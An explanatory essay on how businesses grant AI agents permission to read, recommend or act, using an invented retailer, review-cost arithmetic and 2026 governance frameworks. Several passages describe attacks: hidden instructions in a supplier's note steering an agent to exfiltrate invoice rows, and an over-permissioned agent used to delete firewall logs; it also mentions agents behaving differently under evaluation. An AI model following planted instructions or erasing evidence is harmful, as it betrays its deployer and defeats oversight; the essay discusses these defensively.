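# Permission to act and permission to recommend: authority, identity and evidence for AI agents in business systems

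## What separates acting from recommending?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out by calling software tools. On its own, a language model only produces text. If a customer asks about a late parcel, the model can draft a reply, and a person decides whether to send it. An agent with an email tool can send the reply itself. Businesses now connect agents to the systems that hold customer records, set prices, send messages and store production data. Using a better model does not settle what an agent may do in each system, or who gave it the right to do so.

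Public data give a rough idea of how far agents have moved from drafting to acting. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. It sorts them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email). Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. However, use is estimated from downloads, and agents may never have called some of the downloaded tools. Software development also accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the trend describes programmers' agents better than a shop's.

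### One complaint, from text to changed record

An invented online kitchenware retailer has an agent that can read orders, email customers and change prices. The database account it uses would also let it delete data. Staff handle refunds. A customer writes to complain that the product page advertised a kettle at £35 but the checkout charged her £40 (all figures for this retailer are illustrative).

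The host, which is the program that runs the agent, passes the model the email, the retailer's instructions and a description of each tool. The model responds with a request to look up the order and the product. The host runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then writes that the product page and the price table don't match, and that the retailer should set the price to £35 and refund the customer £5. The kettle will still cost £40 until a person or a program changes the price.

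Next the model produces a tool call, a structured request that makes other software read, write, send or run something. This one is a piece of text containing the name of the price-setting tool, the product's number and the value 35. The host recognises the format and passes the request to the pricing system, which overwrites 40 with 35 and returns a confirmation for the model to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the same sequence for tool-using agents in general. The model therefore does almost the same thing when it recommends a price as when it changes one, because both times it writes text. The difference is in what the surrounding software does with that text, which the retailer decided when it connected the tool.

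The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that configures an agent and connects it to its systems. A principal is a person, organisation or system whose authority an action draws on. For the price change, the principal is the retailer's pricing manager, who may set prices and has passed part of that right to the agent. The customer is not a principal for the price change because she has no right to set prices. Her email started the process, but its contents are information about the case. Surapani and colleagues use "principal" more broadly, for any entity whose authority, identity, obligations or accountability bears on a tool call, which would also include the agent and the pricing system. The narrower sense makes it easier to see where the right to act came from.

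When the call reaches the pricing system, it can make two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, in this case the retailer's agent and not a stranger. Authorization decides whether the request may proceed, in this case whether the agent may set the price of this kettle to £35. An agent with a valid credential can pass the first check and still lack the right to make the change. If the system checked only authentication, it would accept any price the agent submitted, even one penny.

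### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what it is technically able to do, and its authority is what someone with the right to decide has allowed it to do. The retailer's agent is capable of deleting the whole order history, because whoever set up its database account left the delete permission switched on, but it has no authority to delete anything.

People easily distinguish being able to do something from being allowed to do it. A clerk with a key to the stockroom knows that the key is not permission to take the stock. Bucci and Lu argue in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that human workplaces maintain this distinction through rules, professional norms and personal accountability, but that software can maintain it only through explicit design. Where access controls and authorization checks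 are missing or patchy, they write, "capability and authority collapse", and the system acts up to the limit of what it can do. The draft offers no measurements, but its reasoning is hard to fault in the retailer's case, because nothing in the database account distinguishes a deletion that the manager wants from one that she would never allow.

An instruction to the model does not make what an agent can do match what it is allowed to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's assigned role from both its capability and its authority. A model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a valid order to a broker, even though its authority excludes placing orders. Neither the role nor the ability expands what the principal has allowed. Telling the retailer's agent that it is a customer service assistant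 does not give it the right to change prices or prevent it from changing them.

Being correct does not give an agent authority either. If £35 is the right price for the kettle but the pricing manager has reserved all price changes to herself, an agent that makes the change anyway has set the right price without authority. Conversely, if the manager allows any cut of up to half and the agent halves the price of the shop's best-selling pan for no good reason, the decision is bad but authorised. Bucci and Lu make both points, and add that no automated system creates its own authority. Every right that the agent exercises must trace back to a principal who held it or had received it from someone else.

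A list of what the retailer has authorised will still understate what its agent can bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of much larger risks, notes that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, and that a system may influence the person with the right to decide. A recommendation can have large effects, but it has them through somebody else's decision.

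### A test for an action

Bucci and Lu locate the exercise of authority at the moment when a system performs an operation that commits resources or changes the state of its environment. Analysis and recommendation may influence that moment, but on their account they exercise no authority. A working test needs one further condition, about who decides in between:

*An output is an action when it changes something outside the model, or commits the organisation, with no further decision by an authorised person.*

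The new price of the kettle is plainly a change, but commitments are easier to overlook. If the agent emails the customer to promise her £5, she has the retailer's promise in writing even though no money has moved. In a chat window, the model's ordinary text may reach the customer without a separate tool call, so a retailer that reviewed only tool calls would miss the promise. Patel, in *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, an opinion piece for the customer-service trade, suggests that companies begin their inventory by asking, "What customer commitments could this agent create, change or reverse?" That is a better starting point than a list of connected systems, because one system can carry both harmless and binding messages.

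"Further" means after the output exists. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and describe these terms as their own working vocabulary. In the kettle case, the model predicts that £35 is the intended price and recommends it, somebody decides on it, and the pricing system executes it. The test is whether a person with the right to make the decision does so. A tool's type therefore does not determine whether an agent is acting or recommending. Sending email is an action tool in Stein's classification, but if the host holds each message until a colleague releases it, the agent's call becomes an action only on release.

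Some actions look like recommendations. Suppose that the agent writes its suggested prices into a file, and a scheduled program loads the file into the shop every night. Everyone at the retailer calls these entries recommendations, but by the test they are actions, because nobody looks at them before they take effect. When the pricing manager approved the nightly program, she gave the agent authority to set prices, perhaps without realizing it. Her approval does not make the entries recommendations, because she did not decide on the individual prices.

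*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment on credit data in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's policy threshold. A score is only a prediction, but if a rule automatically refuses every applicant whose score is on the wrong side of the threshold, producing the score amounts to refusing the loan. A company that wants the score to remain advice has to put a decision between the model that produces it and the program that applies the rule.

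A draft that goes out unless someone objects is harder to classify. Suppose the agent queues each reply, and the host sends it after, say, thirty minutes unless a member of staff cancels it. The chance to intervene has some value, and a colleague who reads a draft and deliberately lets it go has made a decision. But the host sends unopened drafts in the same way, and the log doesn't distinguish between the two. Since the email can go out without anyone's decision, it counts as an action under the test, and the retailer should give permission for it on that basis.

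An agent needs permission to read data, even when it only looks up a customer's order, which changes no record and promises nobody anything. The lookup is not an action by the test, and it exercises no authority at all on Bucci and Lu's criterion. That criterion seems too lenient, because the lookup copies a name, an address and a purchase history into the model's input, often on another company's computers, and the agent can include them in whatever it writes next, including an email to the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues take the stricter view that reads and writes both need authorization, though their consequences differ. They also point out that a message in an inbox can contain hostile instructions, so reading exposes the agent as well as the data. Permission to read is therefore separate, and is the lowest of four levels: read, recommend, act with approval, and act within limits.

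### Where the distinction comes from

Engineers defined levels between human and machine control long before language models existed. In 1951 Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which encouraged designers to assign each task to one or the other. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels, from full human control to full automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the common idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though the report was never intended to provide it.

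In the best-known version of the scale, approval and veto are neighbouring steps. The computer either carries out its suggestion if the human approves, or gives the human a limited time to stop the action, as the retailer's thirty-minute queue does. If the person does nothing, the email goes out under veto but not under approval.

A single scale of automation can't easily describe a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. An agent that investigates the complaint, works out the correct price and waits for the pricing manager is highly automated in the first two functions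 and hardly at all in the last.

Shneiderman (2020) objected to a different assumption in the ten levels, that more automation must mean less human control. He treated the two as separate dimensions and argued that designers should seek high levels of both. The retailer might approach this by letting the agent change prices all day within a range that the manager sets, monitors and can withdraw. She would control the range closely but no longer decide each price.

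Businesses also divide these rights between people. In an ordinary purchase, a buyer proposes a supplier, a manager with a spending limit approves the order, and someone in accounts pays the invoice. The division is partly a matter of expertise and partly a way to prevent fraud, since a person who can both propose and approve a payment can pay themselves. Patel applies the same division to agents, separating "recommendation rights" from "execution rights", so an agent that may recommend a refund does not automatically have the right to release the funds.

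### What is lost when software takes the last step

Dividing the work between people produces, as a useful by-product, evidence of who made a decision. When a member of staff issues the £5 refund, the payment system stores her login, the time and the amount. This is modest evidence that a particular person, entitled to make refunds, decided on this one. She may have clicked the button without reading, and such weak approval is a separate problem, but the record still identifies someone the retailer can ask.

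If the retailer later gave the agent a refund tool, the customer would still receive the money, but the same entry would show the agent's account. The retailer would have to establish from other records, if it had kept them, whether a person had decided on this refund or had only allowed refunds of this sort some months earlier. Bucci and Lu say such records need to contain the authority that the system asserted, the conditions under which it used that authority, and the point in the chain at which the decision occurred. Without them, an investigator can see that an action occurred but may be unable to tell whether it was within the authority granted.

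Han makes the argument for lending. A credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision with a human reviewer. Give the identical agent the right to refuse the loan, and the bank must be able to explain and reconstruct what the agent did, perhaps six months later for an examiner. Han defines a "Verifiability Gap" for each decision as

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available),

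where the first quantity rises with the authority that the organisation has delegated. The formula sets out a theory; Han does not measure how steeply the requirement rises. His credit experiment does show how the second quantity can fall short. After the model update, an auditor who held only the new model could not reproduce the earlier refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it. Lenders used to meet this duty by pointing to a human underwriter or by running an unchanging model again.

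When an agent acts instead of recommending, the business also loses the pause in which a person might question the decision. A colleague about to promise a customer £500 instead of £5 will probably stop and ask someone. Bucci and Lu observe that human delegates can interpret an unclear limit, seek clarification or decline, so rules for software have to spell out in advance much of what people would have resolved on the spot. A language model can also ask for clarification, but the retailer cannot count on it to do so every time.

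*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an older experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with automation that sometimes failed. They benefited most from having the machine carry out the task while everything worked, but people who had handed over that work recovered less well when the machine failed. The task was not office work and involved no language model, so the size of the effect does not transfer to a shop, but the direction plausibly does. A pricing team that has not changed a price by hand for a year may be slow to correct the agent's pricing mistakes.

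## Which actions should an agent be allowed to take?

An agent's mistakes vary widely in the harm they do. If the retailer's agent tells a customer that her parcel is in Leeds when it is in Luton, a second email corrects the mistake. If the agent deletes the order history, the retailer may never get it back. The retailer therefore has to set the agent's permissions separately for each kind of action, and they will usually differ.

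### Four permission levels

Permission to read lets the agent look up specified data. Permission to recommend lets it also propose an action, and an authorised person decides whether to carry it out. Under permission to act with approval, the agent prepares the whole action, such as a tool call that sets a kettle's price to £35, and the host runs the call once an authorised person approves it. Under permission to act within limits, the host runs the call immediately if it falls within bounds that an authorised person set beforehand.

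Recommending and acting with approval both leave the decision to a person, but approving an action takes less work than carrying out a recommendation. The pricing manager has to type in the new price herself if the agent may only recommend it. If the agent may act with approval, she just presses a button, which is quicker but also easier to do without reading what she is approving.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, has companies sort an agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses two scales, one for what an agent can access and change (its reach) and one for how much it decides for itself (its autonomy). A coding agent that searches every file freely but can change none has more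 autonomy and less reach than one that edits files with a person's approval at each step. Both scales are useful for describing a whole agent, but a single action needs only the autonomy scale because its reach is already clear.

### What places an action on a level

IMDA assesses risk by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. An error is more likely when the task is complex, or when the agent plans its own steps or reads material from outside the organisation. The harm depends more on the action itself, so the retailer should ask whether it can reverse the action, how much it could lose, how many people the action affects, how sensitive the data are, whether the action binds the retailer to outsiders, and how soon someone would notice an error.

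It is easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. Dayos, a business-automation company whose experience IMDA describes, replaced its own helpdesk software with an agent. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access, because Dayos regards these as fully reversible. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. But an impostor who obtains a password reset can read a colleague's files before anyone locks him out, and that disclosure can't be undone. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so readers can't tell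 from it whether Dayos sorted the requests correctly.

The retailer has the same difficulty with prices. It can reset the price of a pan in a second, but it may still have to honour orders placed at the wrong price. IMDA notes that a change is hard to reverse once it has triggered an obligation such as a sale. The loss from a wrong price also grows with the number of buyers, so an error on the best-selling pan during a promotion is riskier than the same error on a ladle that sells twice a week.

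An email can also bind the retailer, for example by promising a refund. The World Economic Forum distinguishes authority to represent an organisation from authority to make binding commitments, and requires the organisation to grant the latter authority explicitly. The retailer can let the agent write to customers in the retailer's name but leave any promise of money to a member of staff.

IMDA's list of factors, which it describes as incomplete, omits how soon someone would notice an error. That factor belongs there because many losses grow with time. Suppose the agent sets the kettle's price £2 too low and the shop sells forty a day. The retailer loses £80 if someone notices the next morning and £7,200 if nobody notices for ninety days. The delay can also determine whether an action is reversible. If the retailer keeps backups for thirty days, it can undo a deletion only if someone notices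 within that time.

These factors should not go into an average. An action that is cheap, private and affects one person may still be impossible to undo, and five mild scores would hide the serious one. It is safer to let the worst factor set the level, as in this allocation for the retailer (all limits are illustrative):

| Action | Level | Limits | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading orders | Read | Only orders of the customer whose case is open; no payment details; at most 500 lookups a day | Head of customer service |
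| Emailing customers | Act within limits for routine replies; act with approval for any promise of money or a price | Only to the address on the order; a colleague checks every new template before the agent uses it | Head of customer service |
| Changing prices | Act with approval | One product per request; no cut above 20%; the system stores the old price | Pricing manager |
| Deleting production data | Recommend | The agent's database account loses its delete permission; an engineer carries out any deletion | Head of engineering |

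The owner in the last column grants the permission, can withdraw it and answers for what the agent does with it. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, requires government bodies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, including those it reaches on its own over several steps. The World Economic Forum goes further and asks for named owners for each part of the job, including granting authority, accepting the risk and supervising serious actions. A large bank may have enough managers for that. A small shop can more realistically name one owner for each action, which still prevents the common outcome in which the engineers who connected a tool decide by default what the agent may do with it.

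### When a review pays for itself

Having someone check every action costs time, and for some actions the time is worth more than the mistakes it prevents. Let *p* be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *L* the average loss from a wrong one, *d* the share of wrong ones that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the retailer expects to lose *p* × *L* on each action. With review, it pays *c* and still loses money on the errors that the reviewer misses, which comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is the cheaper choice when

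*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that one review prevents on average. The following figures are illustrative and assume that a reviewer catches 70% of errors and that each review costs £1.50 of staff time:

| Action | Error rate | Loss per error | Loss prevented per review | Expected loss remaining per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1% | £40 | £0.28 | £0.12 |
| Price change | 1% | £5,000 | £35 | £15 |
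| Deletion | 0.1% | £2 million | £1,400 | £600 |

Checking an email would cost the retailer £1.50 and save 28 pence. If the agent sends 10,000 emails a month, checking them all costs £15,000 and prevents £2,800 of losses. Checking a price change also costs £1.50 but saves £35, so the pricing manager should approve each one.

A business can also use the formula to decide which actions of the same kind need review. With these error and detection rates, review saves money when a mistake would cost more than £1.50 ÷ (1% × 70%), or about £214. A mistake in an email about a parcel would cost much less than this, and one in an email offering a customer £500 would cost much more. A mistaken change of a few pence in the price of the slow-selling ladle would also cost less than £214, so the pricing manager could eventually let the agent make such changes within limits.

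Reviewing a deletion saves far more than it costs, but it still isn't good enough, because £600 of expected loss remains each time. With one deletion a week, the retailer faces roughly a 1.5% chance each year that the agent makes a catastrophic error and the reviewer misses it. The £600 average also understates the problem, because the retailer loses either nothing or £2 million, and a small company may not survive a £2 million loss.

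The retailer can reduce this risk much further by changing the action than by reviewing it. It can remove the agent's delete permission, as in the table of permissions, or have the database hide "deleted" records for thirty days before erasing them. If someone notices a wrong deletion in that time and repairing it costs £2,000 in staff time, the expected loss falls to £2 per deletion without review. A review would then save only £1.40, less than it costs.

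### Where the formula fails

The retailer doesn't know *p*, but it can estimate it by counting errors in the agent's past actions. If the agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. It takes about 300 price changes without an error to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 deletions without an error to show a rate below 0.1%, which is almost 58 years at one deletion a week. The record loses much of its value whenever the retailer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. If someone is attacking the agent through the emails it reads, *p* is no longer a stable rate, because the attacker can keep rewriting the message until it works.

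The detection rate *d* is a guess too, and busy reviewers may catch far fewer than 70% of errors. But the retailer can at least test its reviewers by planting mistakes among the actions they check.

Errors also tend to occur together. If the agent misreads a supplier's price list, it gets every product on the list wrong. This leaves the average loss per action unchanged, but it makes very large losses in a single day more likely and changes what is worth reviewing. Suppose the agent writes one template and sends it to 10,000 customers. If there is a 1% chance that the template contains an error costing £40 per customer, a £1.50 check of the template prevents an expected loss of £2,800. That check is worth paying for before the first email goes out, but checking each email separately is not. This is why the retailer's table includes a limit on new templates.

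A mistake can also spread from one agent to others. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that later results in orders that are far too large or too small. The World Economic Forum warns that many of a company's agents may run on the same model, so a single weakness can affect all of them at once. A company that calculates the risk of each agent separately will miss these risks.

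Some harms can't be expressed as a value of *L*. Suppose the agent sends a customer's new address to an old email account that her violent former partner still reads. The retailer's own loss might be a £40 goodwill payment, and the formula would then rank the email with one about a late parcel. The retailer should also include the customer's loss, but no sum of money can accurately represent it.

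The formula can miss unfair treatment in another way. IMDA lists biased actions among the main risks of agents, with examples from hiring, grants and the choice of suppliers. If the retailer's agent offered goodwill credits more readily to customers with certain surnames, each email would look reasonable. Even a careful reviewer who read the emails one by one would miss the bias, because it is visible only across many decisions.

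### Why harmless reads add up

The calculation is least helpful for reads, because 50,000 order lookups do much more than 50,000 times the damage of one. A single lookup does almost no damage, so multiplying its loss by any error rate gives a fraction of a penny, which would never justify restricting reads.

Part of the reason is quantity. One order contains a name, an address and a list of kitchenware, but all the orders together make up the retailer's customer list, which a competitor or a fraudster would pay for. An agent making one lookup a second could copy 50,000 orders in under fourteen hours.

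A few ordinary records can also reveal something sensitive when they are combined. Suppose one order shows that a customer bought a bottle steriliser in March, and a later one has a different surname, a new address and a delivery instruction not to call at the old one. A colleague handling a complaint might see any of these records, and the retailer has never classified any of them as sensitive. Together, they suggest that she has had a baby, has left her partner and does not want him to know where she lives.

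*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote in 2026 with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, points out that agent systems attract attackers because they gather users' requests, company documents and the keys to other services in one place. It gives the example of a calendar agent that has access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. IMDA adds that the risk rises if an agent has a lasting memory, because it can then carry sensitive data from one session to another.

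Checking each lookup separately cannot prevent this, since every lookup may be legitimate. The retailer has to limit the total number of lookups and how they can be combined. Its table allows the agent to read only the orders of the customer whose case is open, and caps the number of lookups in a day. The retailer should also clear the agent's memory between cases. The remaining risk depends on where the agent can send what it has read. An agent that can read orders and write to any email address can leak those orders, even though each permission looked modest when granted. The World Economic Forum treats exporting data and communicating with outsiders as permissions separate from reading.

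### What the main frameworks advise

Governments and international bodies published several sets of advice on these questions in 2026. None of the four compared here would let the retailer's agent delete production data on its own, but they differ in how firmly they prevent it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. IMDA recommends approval for irreversible actions, including permanent deletion. The World Economic Forum advises companies to keep a register of serious actions that records whether each is reversible, what check it must pass and who approves it.

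The DTA requires agencies to enable human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions, but it allows agents to run on their own while people watch and step in when needed. That works for a slow process, but nobody has time to stop a deletion that takes a second. The DTA recommends approval for powerful tools but does not require it.

The frameworks disagree most about which tasks are suitable for agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but define neither term. Order histories are personal data, so on a literal reading the retailer's agent would not be allowed to look up a parcel. Yet the same guidance describes approval for system resets and several layers of checks for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents performed only low-risk tasks. The most sensible reading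 is that a company should choose low-risk tasks and use approvals as a second barrier in case an agent goes beyond those tasks. This fits the agencies' request for controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier work by itself.

IMDA sets no such ceiling. It tells organisations to weigh the risks of each use against the benefits and to accept that some risk will remain. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the ministry MDDI, presented the framework as a world first when IMDA launched it in January 2026. IMDA expanded the text in May after comments from more than sixty companies. It is stricter about OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that its developers released with few security controls, and advises against using it unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

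The World Economic Forum advises companies to start with low-risk uses that are reversible and do little harm if they go wrong, then expand the agent's authority as evidence accumulates. The DTA also expects agents to take on substantial work and sees particular value in high-volume public services, but its standard bars agencies from going beyond early design until they have confirmed that their data are good and secure enough for the planned level of autonomy. When it announced the standard in June, the DTA (2026) gave two examples: gathering data for compliance reviews, and collating information so that staff can approve applications. The agent prepares the work in both, and in the second staff explicitly keep the decision. But applications for public services are full of sensitive information, so an agency that follows the DTA could easily go against the advice of Australia's cyber centre.

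IMDA includes "sending communications" among the irreversible actions that may require human approval, but this category is too broad for the retailer. The arithmetic above suggests that approving every routine email would cost over five times as much as it saves. IMDA is right that nobody can unsend an email, but reversibility is only one of the factors, and a message about a parcel does little harm. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. The retailer can follow the spirit of the advice by requiring approval for emails about promises and refunds, but not for parcel updates.

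"Approval" can also come from software. The World Economic Forum accepts checks by fixed software rules when volumes are high. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several AI agents jointly approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. Automated checks may well prevent errors, but an agent that has to pass only these is acting within limits rather than with a person's approval. A manager who believes her agent needs approval should find out who or what gives it.

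None of these texts binds a private retailer. They are also weak evidence about which allocation of permissions works best. The Five Eyes agencies illustrate their advice with hypothetical scenarios, the World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews, and the companies in IMDA's case studies mostly describe how they set up their own systems. None of the four texts measures whether organisations that follow its advice suffer fewer losses. Their agreement about irreversible actions still has some value, because it follows from a simple argument that doesn't depend on any particular error rate.

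### Caution or graduated authority?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend "graduated autonomy", with access that increases in phases, so their position is closer to the World Economic Forum's than the advice on low-risk tasks suggests. The two sides disagree mainly about how far an organisation should go now.

The case for caution is strongest where a business can't estimate the risk. The agencies warn that methods for testing agents are immature and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They also observe that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, so an agent can have access to a great deal even when its task looks harmless. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent the sensible task of installing security updates, but also gives it much wider access to files than the task needs. An employee asks it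 to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, so the employee has used it to delete the evidence of what passed through the company's network.

Sometimes a business also gives up little by being cautious, because it doesn't need an agent. The World Economic Forum recommends agents where a company can describe the goal but not every step towards it, and ordinary automation where the steps are fixed. Ordinary automation is probably enough for a parcel update. A conventional program can fill in the tracking number and send the email, and nobody can make it do anything else by giving it new instructions in a message.

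Those who favour graduated authority can reply that caution has drawbacks too. On the illustrative figures, reviewing all emails wastes £12,200 a month, and customers wait longer. It also occupies staff who could be reviewing price changes. A company that only lets its agent recommend learns how good the recommendations are, but not how the agent handles a live system timing out halfway through a change. Test environments help, though the World Economic Forum acknowledges that they can't fully reproduce real operation. It also notes that employees now build agents with simple tools, and that useful ones spread from team to team. A company that forbids all agent actions may therefore still have agents that employees built, with no assigned owners and no limits on what they can do.

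IMDA describes how the pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, decides what agents may do. MSD distinguishes five levels of agency, with a light approval process for the lowest and more scrutiny as the level rises. It is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't allow the higher levels until that software is in place. MSD therefore avoids spending as much effort on a note-taking agent as on one that changes clinical records, although the case study doesn't report how well the arrangement has worked.

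Evidence for raising an agent's level has to concern the action in question. Good performance with small stakes probably predicts good performance with larger ones when the action is the same and the inputs are similar, so a long run of correct small price changes is a reason to let the agent make slightly larger ones. Good performance at one action is very weak evidence about a different one. The retailer would be wrong to count ten thousand accurate parcel emails as evidence that the agent can be trusted with refunds. How much evidence should be required is a separate question.

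For most of the retailer's actions, this favours graduated authority, because the agent's early mistakes cost little. Deletion is the exception, because the retailer cannot safely run thousands of trials when a single wrong deletion might destroy the business. It could run them after making deletions reversible, but a wrong deletion would then cost about £2,000 instead of £2 million, so the retailer would need much less evidence to allow deletions.

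## When does human approval keep the decision with a person?

The retailer's agent may change a price only with the pricing manager's approval, so formally she decides every price. Suppose she has approved 500 requests in a row, most of them within seconds. If she would have approved them whatever they contained, her approval made no difference to any price, and in practice the agent has been setting them. The log of her clicks would look the same if she had judged each request on its contents.

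A high approval rate alone doesn't show that this has happened. If 99% of the agent's requests are right, an attentive manager approves about 99% of them, and a manager who never reads them approves 100%. The two differ only in how they handle the few wrong requests, so the retailer needs to know what share of those its manager stops. That share is the detection rate *d* in the review formula, and the retailer guessed it was 70%.

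The guess may be far too high because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bainbridge argued in a 1983 essay on the "ironies" of automation that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it and takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues review this research in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) and report that later studies found people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable. The manager can therefore miss a larger share of errors as the agent improves. Suppose that she catches 70% of errors when 5% of requests are wrong, but only 20% when 1% are wrong (illustrative figures). Undetected errors then fall from 1.5% of all requests to 0.8%, but they would have fallen to 0.3% if she had still caught 70%.

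Dissanayake and colleagues also tested how well people oversee an agent by asking 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The retailer would therefore learn very little by asking the pricing manager whether she is sure. Knowledge of the subject did help. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

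### What a reviewer needs

An approval is a decision only if the reviewer could have found a reason to refuse and acted on it. She has to see the exact action and have enough information to judge it. She also needs time, the authority to refuse, and some independence from whoever prepared the request.

The exact action means the values the pricing system will receive. An agent might describe a request as "correct the kettle's price to match the product page" while its tool call sets the price to £3.50. The manager can catch this only if the host shows her the call itself, with the old and new prices. Her approval should cover only those values, so the host must ask again if the agent changes them afterwards.

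Even the exact values may not be enough for a reviewer to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier step and to the user's original restriction.

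To test how much this information helps, they split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
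| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Reviewers also have to trust the software that works out the consequence. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to do this flagged 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and even the best-informed volunteers approved almost a quarter of those. A reviewer who sees only one unsafe request in a hundred would probably approve a larger share of them.

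For a price change, the retailer could show the manager the advertised price, what it paid for the product, and a line such as "this sells the kettle for £4 less than it cost us" (an illustrative figure).

Careful reading takes time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects. But successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched agents depended on risk, trust and time pressure. Several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

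The manager can lose the power to refuse in practice even if she still has a button for it. If the retailer judges her by how quickly she clears her queue, or if refusing a request means redoing the whole job by hand, she has good reasons to approve. It helps if she can correct a request instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers both options: a plain confirmation, and a "return of control" in which the human operator can change the values or add context before the action runs.

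### One person prepares, another releases

Companies used a version of this control for payments long before AI agents. A clerk enters a supplier's bank details and the amount, and the payment system holds the entry. A second person, logged in under her own name, compares it with the supplier's invoice and the original order, and either releases the payment or sends it back. The system doesn't let the clerk release her own entry. Banks often call this "maker-checker" or the "four-eyes principle". It makes fraud harder and gives a second person the chance to catch honest mistakes.

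An agent that prepares a payment for a person to release fits the same pattern only if that person did not also tell the agent to prepare it. If the pricing manager tells the agent to halve the price of a pan and then approves the change, her approval confirms only that the agent understood her. That is enough for a price she is entitled to set, but not for a refund, because a dishonest employee could have the agent prepare a payment to a friend and then release it himself. The retailer should require a second person to release refunds above a modest amount. Coding agents usually lack this separation, since the developer who sets the task also answers the agent's requests for permission.

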